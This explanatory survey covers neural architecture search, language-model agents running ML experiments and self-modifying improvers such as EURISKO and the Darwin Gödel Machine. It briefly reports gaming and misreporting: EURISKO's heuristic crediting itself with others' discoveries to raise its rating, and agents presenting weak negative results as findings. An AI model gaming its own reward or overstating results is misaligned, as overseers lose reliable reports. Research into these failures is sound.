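At Google Brain, Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network, the controller, to design others. Each cycle of their CIFAR-10 search had four steps:

1. The controller writes a design as a list of choices. For each layer it picks the height, width and number of the filters (small pattern detectors that the layer slides across the image), and which earlier layers feed into it.
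2. A program builds this network and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 photographs.
3. The program measures accuracy on 5,000 validation photographs. The reward *R* is the best accuracy from the last five passes, cubed.
4. The program makes the choices in this design more probable if *R* is above *b*, a running average for earlier designs, and less probable if it is below.

The last step moves the controller's parameters in proportion to (*R* − *b*) × ∇ log *P*, where *P* is the probability the controller gave to the design. Suppose *b* is 0.73 and a new design reaches 92 percent accuracy. Its reward *R* is 0.92³, or about 0.78, which is higher than *b*, so every choice in the design becomes a little more likely.

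With 64 combinations of filter settings per layer, a 15-layer network has about 10²⁷ possible designs, not counting the different ways to connect the layers. Zoph and Le tried 12,800 designs, training 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs.

The first search produced a 15-layer network with an error of 5.50 percent. People did much of the remaining work. They allowed two pooling layers, which shrink the image, at positions they had fixed, and a new search reached 4.47 percent. They then added 40 filters to every layer of the resulting network, which lowered the error to 3.65 percent. The best hand-designed network of a similar type had an error of 3.74 percent, and a newer one that used an extra technique to save parameters had 3.46 percent.

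On Penn Treebank, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that some networks apply to each word in turn. The resulting network had a perplexity of 62.4, down from the previous best of 66.0. The cell also slightly improved a translation system that was not used in the search. Zoph and Le also found that the controller designed better cells than random search did on this benchmark.

The controller got better at proposing designs during the search, but people had written the rule that updated it, and the search never changed that rule. In work on learned optimizers, by contrast, training also shapes the update rule. The search did find a cell that beat the LSTM, the standard hand-designed cell used in the controller itself. Zoph and Le could easily have taken a recursive step by rebuilding the controller with the new cell and testing whether it searched better, but they reported no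 such experiment. The gain would probably have been small, since nearly all the computation went into training thousands of candidates.

### Evolution and weight sharing

Other researchers replaced the controller with evolution. In a version called regularized evolution, a program keeps a population of, say, 100 trained designs. It draws ten at random, copies the most accurate and changes one operation or connection in the copy. It then trains the new design, adds it to the population and discards the oldest member. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search with Performance Prediction* (2021) describes an early large-scale project that started from very simple networks and produced classifiers comparable to the hand-designed ones of 2017.

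These searches took a lot of computation. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) lists 3,150 GPU-days for AmoebaNet, an evolved network, and 2,000 for NASNet, which a controller generated. AmoebaNet was still an achievement, because it reached 2.55 percent error on CIFAR-10 with 2.8 million parameters, while a hand-designed network needed 26 million to reach 2.56 percent.

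Weight sharing reduced the computation needed for architecture search by a factor of several thousand. It treats every candidate as part of one large network that contains all the permitted operations and connections. In the simplest version, the program activates a different candidate for each batch of training data, and candidates that use the same operation share its parameters. The program can then score a new candidate without training it from scratch, which brings the total time to about a minute per candidate, and it fully trains only the winner. ENAS, the first such system, needed half a GPU-day per search. DARTS, a popular successor, gives each possible operation a numerical weight, adjusts these weights by gradient descent, and keeps the operations with the largest weights.

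### Tests against random search

Papers on the new methods reported steadily better scores, but each used its own search space and training procedure, and they rarely checked how well a search would do with no strategy. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) recommends two such checks. Random sampling picks one design at random without testing any, so its expected score is the average over the search space. Random search tests many random designs and keeps the best.

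The ENAS paper had trained one random design for comparison, and the DARTS paper had tried 8 on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar tested two versions of random search with about the same computing budget as DARTS. The first saved time by stopping poor designs early. It trained each design for one pass through the data, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this up to 300 passes. This let it try over 300 designs on Penn Treebank and over 700 on CIFAR-10. The second picked random designs and scored them with shared weights.

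| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Random search as previously published | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85 |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89 |
| DARTS, rerun | 55.9 | 2.78 |

Most of architecture search's apparent advantage over random search disappeared once random search had a fair budget, and the rest was about as large as the difference between two runs of the same method. When Li and Talwalkar repeated random search with weight sharing on Penn Treebank using different random seeds, it reached a perplexity of 56.5 instead of 55.5. On CIFAR-10, its error averaged 2.92 percent over six runs, so DARTS kept a small lead. None of the twelve architecture-search papers they examined from leading conferences since 2018 supplied everything needed to reproduce its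 results exactly.

In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared architecture search methods with random sampling. They ran each method ten times on the same search space and trained every chosen design the same way. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 96.86 percent for NAO (a method that learns to predict performance), 96.76 for ENAS, 96.62 for DARTS, and 96.48 for random sampling. On Penn Treebank, random sampling did better on average than DARTS and NAO.

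Yu and colleagues tested whether almost every design in these spaces was good or the searches were failing to find the good ones. They built a space of 32 recurrent cells and trained every cell ten times. None of the three search methods found the best cell in any of its ten runs, so the searches were failing.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to weight sharing. In a much larger space of image networks, using shared weights ranked only about 60 percent of pairs of designs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the space of 32 cells, ranking by shared weights was no better than guessing. When the researchers gave ENAS the true accuracy of each design instead, its average result rose from 91.8 to 93.5 percent. The chance that the best of ten ENAS runs would beat the best of ten random picks rose from 7 to 90 percent.

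The previous section's calculation of selection by a noisy evaluator predicts this pattern. Weight sharing made each test take thousands of times less compute but also made it much less accurate, and the extra tests could not make up for the lost accuracy. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) likewise found that ranking architectures with shared weights gives results related to the true rankings but still far from them.

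Despite these results, search strategy can still be useful. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) cites tests in which guided searches found good designs with less computation than random search, and ENAS did well once its evaluator was accurate.

### What the search space and the training recipe contribute

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, tested eight methods on five image data sets. For each combination of method and data set, they trained eight designs that the method had found and eight random designs from the same space, using the same training recipe so that only the search differed. The searched designs did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 combinations. The average improvement over all 40 works out at about 0.14 percent.

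The researchers then kept the designs random and changed the training procedure. The fullest procedure trained for longer, used wider networks, and added techniques such as blanking out part of each training photograph. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 3 percentage points over the simplest one, while the best search method had gained 0.69 points. With the fullest procedure, the best of eight random designs came within 0.25 points of the record at the time. An automated search had produced one part of this procedure, a scheme for altering training photographs called AutoAugment, so the procedure was not entirely human work.

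Designs in the DARTS search space, which most of these methods used, differ little in accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from it, and all scored between 96.18 and 97.56 percent, with a mean of 97.03. A search that reliably found the best of them would gain about half a point over a random choice. Retraining a design with different random numbers changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, which is enough to reorder many of the designs. Even replacing the permitted operations with deliberately inefficient ones lowered the typical score by only 0.18 points. The hand-designed structure around the operations, including the number of repeated blocks, affected accuracy more than the choice of operations did.

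Penn Treebank has a similar history. The controller's cell beat the LSTM there in 2016, but the LSTM later reached a perplexity of 57.3 when researchers trained it with a technique that randomly disables connections. Figures in Li and Talwalkar show that automated tuning of its hyperparameters lowered this to 56.3, which equals the published ENAS result. The controller's cell had scored 64.0 at a similar size. This shows that the training procedure and its settings had more room for improvement on this benchmark than the cell design. The LSTM isn't necessarily the better design, since better training would presumably have helped the controller's cell too.

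### A search space with a known best design

In most search spaces, nobody knows the best design, so nobody can tell how far a search fell short of it. In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) removed this uncertainty for one space by training every design in it. Each design is a small block of at most seven nodes and nine connections, and each inner node is one of three operations. The full network repeats the block nine times. The space contains 423,624 distinct designs. They trained each one three times at each of four training lengths, which took over 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Researchers can now test a search method on this space in seconds by looking up results in a table.

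Of the 423,624 designs in the search space, the best has an average test accuracy of 94.32 percent. But a search can use only validation scores, which are somewhat noisy. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, calculated that validating every design once and choosing the one with the highest score would yield an average test accuracy of 94.18 percent. This is the realistic ceiling for any search of the space.

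| Method | Designs trained | Average test accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Block modelled on ResNet, a hand-designed network | none | 93.12 |
| Random search | 2,000 | 93.66 |
| Regularized evolution | 2,000 | 93.97 |
| Regularized evolution | 5,000 | 94.04 |
| Neural predictor | about 220 | 94.04 |
| Validation of every design | 423,624 | 94.18 |

On the 10,000 test photographs, the design chosen by random search makes 634 errors on average, and the one chosen by complete validation makes 582. A better search would therefore remove at most 52 errors on average, or 8 percent. Evolutionary search removes 31 of those 52 while training the same number of designs as random search. Random search closes about half of the gap between the ResNet-like block and the design chosen by complete validation.

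Beyond that, a better search can only save computation, and the savings were large. The neural predictor method trains 172 random designs, fits a second network to predict a design's accuracy from its structure, and then trains only the designs with the highest predictions. It matched the result of 5,000 rounds of evolution after training about 220 designs, and roughly reached the ceiling after about 1,000. The search became more than twenty times as efficient, but the networks it found barely improved. A perfect search would train only one design, so at most another thousandfold saving remains.

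A saving like that could lead to further progress if the searcher moved on to a richer space, but it did not do so in these experiments. The ceiling applies only to this table. Ying and colleagues explain that their best design fell short of the 2019 records because they had used few operations, small networks and simple training. Random designs averaged 97.03 percent in an experiment by Yang and colleagues that used richer operations and longer training. That average is 2.7 points above the best of the 423,624 designs in the table, and the difference came from changes that people had made.

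Ying and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters for all designs in the table, which might have favored some of them. They checked this on smaller data sets where they had trained every combination of design and hyperparameters. The ranking with shared hyperparameters correlated at 0.92 with the ranking with each design's best hyperparameters, and the two agreed especially well on the best designs.

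Researchers have also built tables for larger spaces. Lindauer and Hutter describe one, NAS-Bench-301, that covers over 10¹⁸ designs, with about 60,000 trained and the performance of the rest predicted. The original table is still in use, for example as a test problem in *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), a study of methods for searching over combinations.

### Searching over basic operations

All these spaces consist of parts that people already knew to be useful. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes an evolutionary search over whole learning algorithms, written as short programs using only basic mathematical operations. The search started with empty programs, changed programs at random, and kept those that did best on a set of learning tasks.

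An evolutionary search, run on data labelled by randomly generated neural networks, produced neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting each parameter in the direction that lowers the error. The search was not given neural networks or gradient descent as ready-made parts. It also succeeded at distinguishing pairs of classes from CIFAR-10.

In a further experiment, an evolutionary search started from an existing algorithm and adapted it to the task. When overfitting was the main problem, the search produced something like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It produced a learning rate that falls over time when training had to be fast.

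People took years to develop these ideas, so it is impressive that random changes and selection could find them. But these were rediscoveries, and the tasks were small. People also still chose the basic operations, the tasks, the score and the rules of evolution, and the process did not change as the programs it produced got better at learning.

Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design on which large language models are built, in 2017, within a year of the controller experiment. For Penn Treebank, the controller had searched a space of about 6 × 10¹⁶ recurrent cells, all of which process one word at a time and pass a summary to the next step. A transformer compares the words of a passage with each other directly. No cell in that space does this, so even a perfect search of it could not have found the transformer. In 2019, a project called the Evolved Transformer applied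 automated search to transformers, starting with the human design and looking for improvements.

It is hard to establish how much search has contributed to the leading models since then. Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, credit the field with models that match or outperform hand-made ones. AmoebaNet supports this for small image networks, but the question remains open for leading language models because the companies behind the best closed ones disclose little about their architectures.

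### Limited in kind, or by space and budget

On one reading of this record, AutoML can only recombine what people give it, and the advances that matter come from dropping an assumption built into the search space, as the transformer did. On the other reading, only narrow search spaces and small budgets held the searches back, and they would find larger advances with broader spaces and larger budgets.

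The benchmark results fit the second reading better. The DARTS space offered only about half a point of improvement, so small gains there are weak evidence of how good the search was. In NAS-Bench-101, where the best possible result is known, good methods came close to it after training a small fraction of the designs. Where methods failed badly, an inaccurate evaluator explains much of the failure. AutoML-Zero is hard to reconcile with a limit in kind, because gradient descent is one of the most basic ideas in machine learning, and evolution found it once the search space allowed it.

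A wider search space can contain better designs, but it also makes good designs harder to find, so the practical ceiling for a fixed budget can fall. When Zoph and Le let their controller choose one more setting per layer, the step by which each filter moves across the image, the larger space contained every design in the smaller one, yet the error rose from 5.50 to 6.01 percent. Even in NAS-Bench-101, a random pick has only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting one of the dozen or so best designs, and good programs are far rarer among all the programs that basic operations can form.

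People narrowed the search spaces for this reason, using their knowledge of what tends to work to rule out many designs in advance. A search that widens its own space therefore needs another source of such knowledge. The evolutionary search and the controller started with none and had to learn everything from the scores of the designs they trained. Language-model agents that can freely edit training code have already been trained on much of the published research.

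## Experiments in which language-model agents run the search

In March 2026 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a short program in which a language model repeatedly edits the code that trains a much smaller one. Researchers have since used it to compare such agents with older search methods. Others have tested agents on larger research problems, sometimes against human experts. The agents' performance has ranged from beating the experts to failing clearly, depending largely on the kind of task.

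### An agent that edits the training code

The small model in autoresearch has about 50 million parameters and learns to predict web text. The agent may change anything in one file, train.py, and a second file that prepares the data is off limits. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, ran the loop like this:

1. The agent reads the best version of train.py so far and the results of earlier runs.
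2. It writes a complete new version, which may change the architecture, the settings, the rule that updates the parameters, or the training loop itself.
3. The program trains a fresh model with the new code for five minutes on one GPU and measures its bits per byte on validation text.
4. If this is the lowest value yet, the new file becomes the starting point for the next edit. Otherwise the program goes back to the previous best.

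Bits per byte, the usual loss in other units, is the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. Because every run lasts five minutes, a change that improves learning but slows each training step has to improve it enough to make up for the fewer steps completed. Karpathy's agent reached about 0.978 in fewer than 100 runs. The starting code scored about 0.991 when Ferreira and colleagues ran it.

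By editing the file, the agent can also go beyond a fixed list of options. In this model, for example, some layers compare each word with all earlier words, and others compare it only with nearby ones. A four-letter pattern sets the order of the two kinds of layer. Ferreira and colleagues' list of settings includes six of the sixteen possible patterns, but an agent that edits the file can write any of the other ten or replace the comparison with a different operation.

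### Older methods on the same problem

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether this freedom helps. They extracted 14 settings from train.py, including the number of layers and several learning rates, and chose a range for each. They ran each of nine methods with three random seeds, allowing 24 hours of training time per run. The language models' own running time did not count toward the 24 hours. Designs that needed too much memory crashed within about 30 seconds, and the researchers gave them a very bad score of 100.

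The classical methods included CMA-ES, TPE and SMAC. CMA-ES draws new settings from a bell-shaped distribution, moving its centre towards settings that scored well and stretching it in the directions where they were found. TPE sorts past runs into a good group and the rest, then proposes values that are much more common in the good group than in the rest. SMAC predicts scores with a set of decision trees. Among the language-model methods, LLAMBO uses the model to predict how untried settings would score, and the researchers tested two versions of it.

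| Method | May edit code | Best bits per byte, average of three runs | Standard deviation | Crashed runs, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (hybrid) with Claude Opus 4.6 | no | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | no | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15 |
| TPE | no | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5 |
| SMAC | no | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36 |
| CMA-ES | no | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16 |
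| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | yes | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12 |
| LLAMBO, as in its original paper | no | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48 |
| Random search | no | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56 |
| LLAMBO, later software version | no | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | no | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1 |

Within the fixed list, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES clearly beat the methods that used only a language model. LLAMBO gave its model information about earlier crashes in at least one of the two versions, but the model's proposals still crashed about as often as random ones. The agent that chose from the list made tiny changes, hardly ever crashed, and ended almost where it had started.

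The agents did better when they could edit the code. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that editing narrows but does not close the gap to the classical methods. But with Opus 4.6 the remaining gap to TPE is 0.0002, and repeated runs of either method differ by about ten times that, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. A much smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, made no real progress by editing code and finished at 0.9910.

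Centaur combines the two approaches. CMA-ES directs the search, but on 30 percent of runs a language model receives its proposal, its current distribution, the five best designs and the last 20 results, and may change the proposal. CMA-ES learns from the outcome whether or not the proposal was changed. In one case, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and switched every layer to the short kind of comparison, which gave the best result so far.

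With Opus 4.6, Centaur's lead over TPE is larger than the usual spread between runs, but there were only three runs. The paper's claim that a 0.8-billion-parameter model is enough to beat every classical method rests on another difference of 0.0002. In one search that the paper describes in detail, the language model made 88 of the 275 proposals and found 6 of the 24 new bests. That means 7 percent of its proposals set a new best, compared with about 10 percent of those from CMA-ES. When the language model made 80 percent of the proposals, results were worse than with CMA-ES alone.

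### Nine other objectives

TPE's success depended on the objective. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) kept Karpathy's small language model but replaced the single goal of low loss with nine goals, such as the fewest parameters or the least memory. A design qualified if it stayed within limits on other resources and scored below 1.05 bits per byte, a threshold slightly worse than the starting program's score. Each search got 100 experiments, each with up to ten minutes of training.

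The researchers tested six agent harnesses. A harness is the code that gives a language model tools, memory and a working procedure. They ran each one with Claude Opus 5 and with GPT-6 Astra, and compared them with TPE searching a fixed list of settings. The table covers five of the nine goals, and its agent results use Opus 5.

| Goal (lower is better) | Starting program | TPE | Simple sequential agent | Best agent |
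|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, millions | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 13.2 |
| Training tokens to reach the required quality, millions | 399 | 388 | 152 | 152 |
| Training time to reach it, seconds | 600 | 510 | 210 | 210 |
| Peak training memory, GiB | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Memory per request when in use, KiB | 33,790 | 17,790 | 1 | 1 |

TPE came last overall. These agents used a newer model than Opus 4.6, which may explain part of the reversal, but the result in the last row is mostly due to changes that a list of settings can't include. Shrinking a model reduces the memory it needs for each request, but cutting that memory by a factor of more than 30,000 requires a different design.

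The sequential agent keeps one program, tries one change at a time and adopts the changes that help. It came second with both language models, ahead of several harnesses that coordinate teams of agents or maintain trees of hypotheses. These more elaborate procedures added little, at least on problems of this size.

Across all the searches, the researchers counted 32 distinct findings, 20 of which the searches had accepted as improvements. For example, agents saved parameters by replacing the model's eight separate blocks of layers with a single block applied eight times, then added learned multipliers that adjust the block's effect at each depth. Human researchers had recently published a closely related technique, and many of the other findings also resemble published work. It is therefore hard to know how much the agents invented rather than recalled, though the researchers note that the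 mechanisms often differ in detail.

### Tuning or redesign

Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that agents free to change anything do more than adjust settings such as learning rates. Two agents, one using Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days to build a system that recognizes collisions in dashcam videos. In the subset of experiments Li analysed, the choice of architecture accounted for 94 percent of the variation in scores, and settings within an architecture accounted for 6 percent.

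This figure reflects the task more than the agents. They chose from six networks for extracting features from video, five for combining features over time and four ways of pooling them, which makes 120 architectures. One feature extractor, V-JEPA 2, was far better than the others, and all of the 100 best experiments used it. A random search that tried all six extractors would also have found that architecture explained most of the variation. Choosing among 120 combinations of existing parts is also a small architecture search by the standards of the previous section.

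Li's comparison with random search is more informative, but it gives the agents an advantage. After 50 experiments, the agents had reached an average precision of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random designs (a score of 1 means the system ranks every collision above every other clip). But Li started the count after the last of four software bugs had been fixed, when the agents already had results from thousands of earlier experiments.

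From then on, the gap to the best score predicted by Li's fitted curve shrank in proportion to *N*^(−0.11), where *N* is the number of experiments. Doubling the number of experiments therefore closes about 7 percent of the gap, and halving the gap takes more than 500 times as many experiments. Much of the earlier progress had come from fixing the bugs.

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly examines what agents change. It contains ten research repositories, each with a different kind of training algorithm, such as reinforcement learning, learning from human preferences, or making a model forget specific material. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the algorithm, and it tests its ideas with an approximate measure that takes little compute. The researchers then run the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with a test that the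 agent could not use.

On this scale, each repository's own algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. One repository's algorithm removes weights from a language model in a single pass, which leaves the model with a perplexity of 53.4. An agent that lowers the perplexity to 16.2 removes 30 percent of the remaining loss and scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37.

The researchers ran six models at various levels of reasoning effort, 29 combinations in all, on each of the ten tasks. The average score was 0.166, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent returned something worse than the original algorithm or nothing usable.

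These scores understate how much of the achievable improvement agents made, because some of the perfect results are impossible. A perplexity of 1, for example, would require a loss of zero, which is below the entropy of ordinary text. An average of 0.166 therefore doesn't mean that agents missed most of the achievable improvement.

A language model classified the changes in 263 submissions:

- 141 submissions, or 54 percent, changed only how the training run was carried out, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved version of the model to keep.
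- 122 submissions, or 46 percent, changed how the model learns. Of all 263, 87 altered the loss that training minimizes, 66 added a new source of supervision and 21 changed the training data, with some overlap.

Submissions that changed how the model learns scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the others. Stronger models made such changes more often, so the difference does not show how much the changes themselves helped. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the share of submissions that made such changes from 8 to 64 percent, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

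Some of the largest gains came from replacing the problem with an easier one. In the reinforcement-learning task, a model learns to solve puzzles by trial and error, and with the original algorithm it solved 17 percent of them. Several agents instead generated puzzles in bulk, labelled every step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. Five of the 29 combinations reached 100 percent this way or with a close variant. The approach was sensible, but it works only where a program can already compute the right answer, so it would not help train a model on problems that nobody can solve yet.

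### Comparison with human experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results when someone else writes the code. Their eight tasks are secret, but they published another they had decided not to use. The task is to select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The goal is for a small model trained on the selection to predict clean text well in all nine languages, which count equally. The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so one decision is how often to repeat the Zulu pages.

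The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and budget, but without AI help in planning experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

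If the expert needed 40 GPU hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The baseline is the best expert attempt at each task, so an average expert would have done worse. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run including salary.

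Among 20 models released since 2023, the multiplier of the leading ones doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. The quality of their final results doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Both trends can hold because many GPU hours late in a run bring only a small improvement. A slightly better researcher can therefore reach the expert's final score many hours earlier.

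Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. It found no new component in any of them, or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The best submissions mostly combined known methods, and some modified one. The experts' submissions contained no new components either. Of these, 20 percent followed an existing recipe, 72 percent combined known components and 8 percent modified one. A well-defined task with a 40-hour budget apparently does little to encourage invention by people or models.

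The experts still handled noise better. The strongest first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so some of its apparent improvements could have been the lucky scores described in earlier sections.

### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on problems where no numerical score measures progress. The problems came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the research question, six days, $3,000 of model usage, further credits for GPUs, and web access. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and the original authors then graded the result as reviewers.

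They rejected both papers, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small data sets that they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, then presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, never fundamentally changed direction afterwards, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

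The reviewers may have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. However, the agents also asked AI reviewers for feedback during the work, and those reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The researchers repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since.

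Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested some of these newer models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

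On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in older models. But the score of 82 percent suggests that the weaknesses are becoming less severe, and a model that falls short of an employee can still take over much of the work.

### Why the results depend on the task

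Opus 4.8 was tested in both TasteVal and the study of open-ended research. In TasteVal its compute multiplier was 0.84, close to the best human attempts. It did about as well (0.80) when it also wrote and ran the code, so the division of labor does not explain the result. In the open-ended study, it wrote two papers that experts rejected outright. The two studies used different harnesses, but their tasks differed more.

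TasteVal supplies a question, a starting point and a metric that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. To test how much the metric matters, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it and the validation data on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, this could be chance, and the experts in the comparison still had the metric. If the effect is real, losing the metric makes a model about half as efficient.

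Opus 5.0 coped by using public data to build its own tests, based on its guess about the hidden tests. It could do this because the task still had a correct measure to guess. In open-ended research, someone has to decide what evidence would answer the question, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues chose badly. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made, but the agents only added caveats to their papers and kept the flawed designs. An agent can use a score to reject a bad change without understanding why it is bad, but it benefits from criticism only if it can think of a better experiment.

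Judgements of research are also much noisier than a validation score. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, looking for pairs on which experienced researchers agree. Even so, Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the test's preferred proposal only 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An agent trained or selected on such judgements would therefore learn more slowly than one with a reliable score.

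For tasks that do have a score, whether an agent beats an older method seems to depend on how much room is left for structural changes. When Ferreira and colleagues asked for the lowest loss from code that already worked well, most of the available gain came from careful tuning, which TPE does very well. The nine goals in Auto-Research Arena rewarded large changes to the design, which agents could make but TPE could not.

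### Better researchers on fixed tasks

TasteVal comes close to the swap test described in the first section. Each model gets the same materials and GPU hours, and a held-out test scores the result. Later models do much better, so by this measure they are better improvers, at least on small problems with a clear score. But TasteVal doesn't show how they got better. People built them with more computing power and more data, and earlier models could have contributed a lot or almost nothing.

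TasteVal's tasks also stay the same as models improve, while the problems left for real research may get harder. If models become twice as efficient at research but the next advance takes twice as many experiments, their TasteVal scores double while AI progress continues at the same pace. A benchmark with fixed tasks can measure the gain in efficiency, but not how many more experiments the next advance requires.

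Improvements found in small experiments may not carry over to large ones. Chen, Ge and colleagues took six programs that had won with ten minutes of training and trained them for an hour. After 30 minutes, each had reached its level of quality with 28 to 43 percent less time, data or updates than the original program needed. After 60 minutes, all six were worse than the original. In at least two, the learning rate fell almost to zero within half an hour, which suits a short run but leaves a program learning little for the rest of a longer one.

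Ideas may carry over better than finished programs. The same researchers gave a new agent the collected findings and asked it to design the best model for an hour of training. Its model reached 0.911 bits per byte, versus 0.930 for the original program at the same size. The researchers did not compare it with an agent that lacked the findings, so the improvement may have come more from the extra search than from the earlier discoveries.

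In these experiments the agents improved small models, training code and papers, but none of those improvements went back into the agents themselves. Even in the longest search, the agents had far more results to read by the ten-thousandth experiment than at the start, but their method of using those results had not improved.

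## Experiments in which a system changes its own method of improvement

A few research groups have built systems that can change their own improver. Experiments with these systems come closest to recursive self-improvement, although people still kept important parts of every system fixed, such as the tests or the underlying language model. Researchers have run swap tests on two of the systems. In one, the evolved improver did far better than the original, but on a problem with an unusually easy first step. In the other, the evolved improver did about as well as the agent that had produced it.

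### EURISKO and optimizers that train themselves

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO rewrote and rated its own problem-solving rules, called heuristics. According to *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, EURISKO designed fleets for a space battle game by simulating battles and adjusting its strategy after defeats. It won the game's national tournament in 1981 and won again in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules.

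EURISKO raised the ratings of heuristics that were credited with useful discoveries. One heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers when others had found something, and its rating rose almost to the maximum although it had discovered nothing important.

The wins show that EURISKO could find good fleets while Lenat pruned bad rules by hand. Only a swap test could have shown whether its later heuristics were better than its early ones at producing new heuristics.

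Neural networks allow a more direct loop. An optimizer is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its parameters. A learned optimizer replaces the hand-written rule with a neural network, which also needs training. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a learned optimizer from 2021 that Metz and colleagues trained using the optimizer itself. Metz's group used a form of population-based training, in which many versions train side by side and altered copies of the best replace the worst.

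In this design, a better optimizer immediately speeds up its own training. But the loop improves only the optimizer, and even a perfect optimizer cannot lower the loss below the minimum that the network's architecture and data allow.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would change its code only after proving that the change helps. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a test instead of a proof. It is a coding agent that edits its own harness, while the language model inside it stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 80 rounds, each with four steps:

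1. The program keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains a single agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.
2. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favoring agents with high scores and few working offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
3. A language model reads the logs of the parent's coding tests and proposes one new feature. The parent then writes this feature into its own code.
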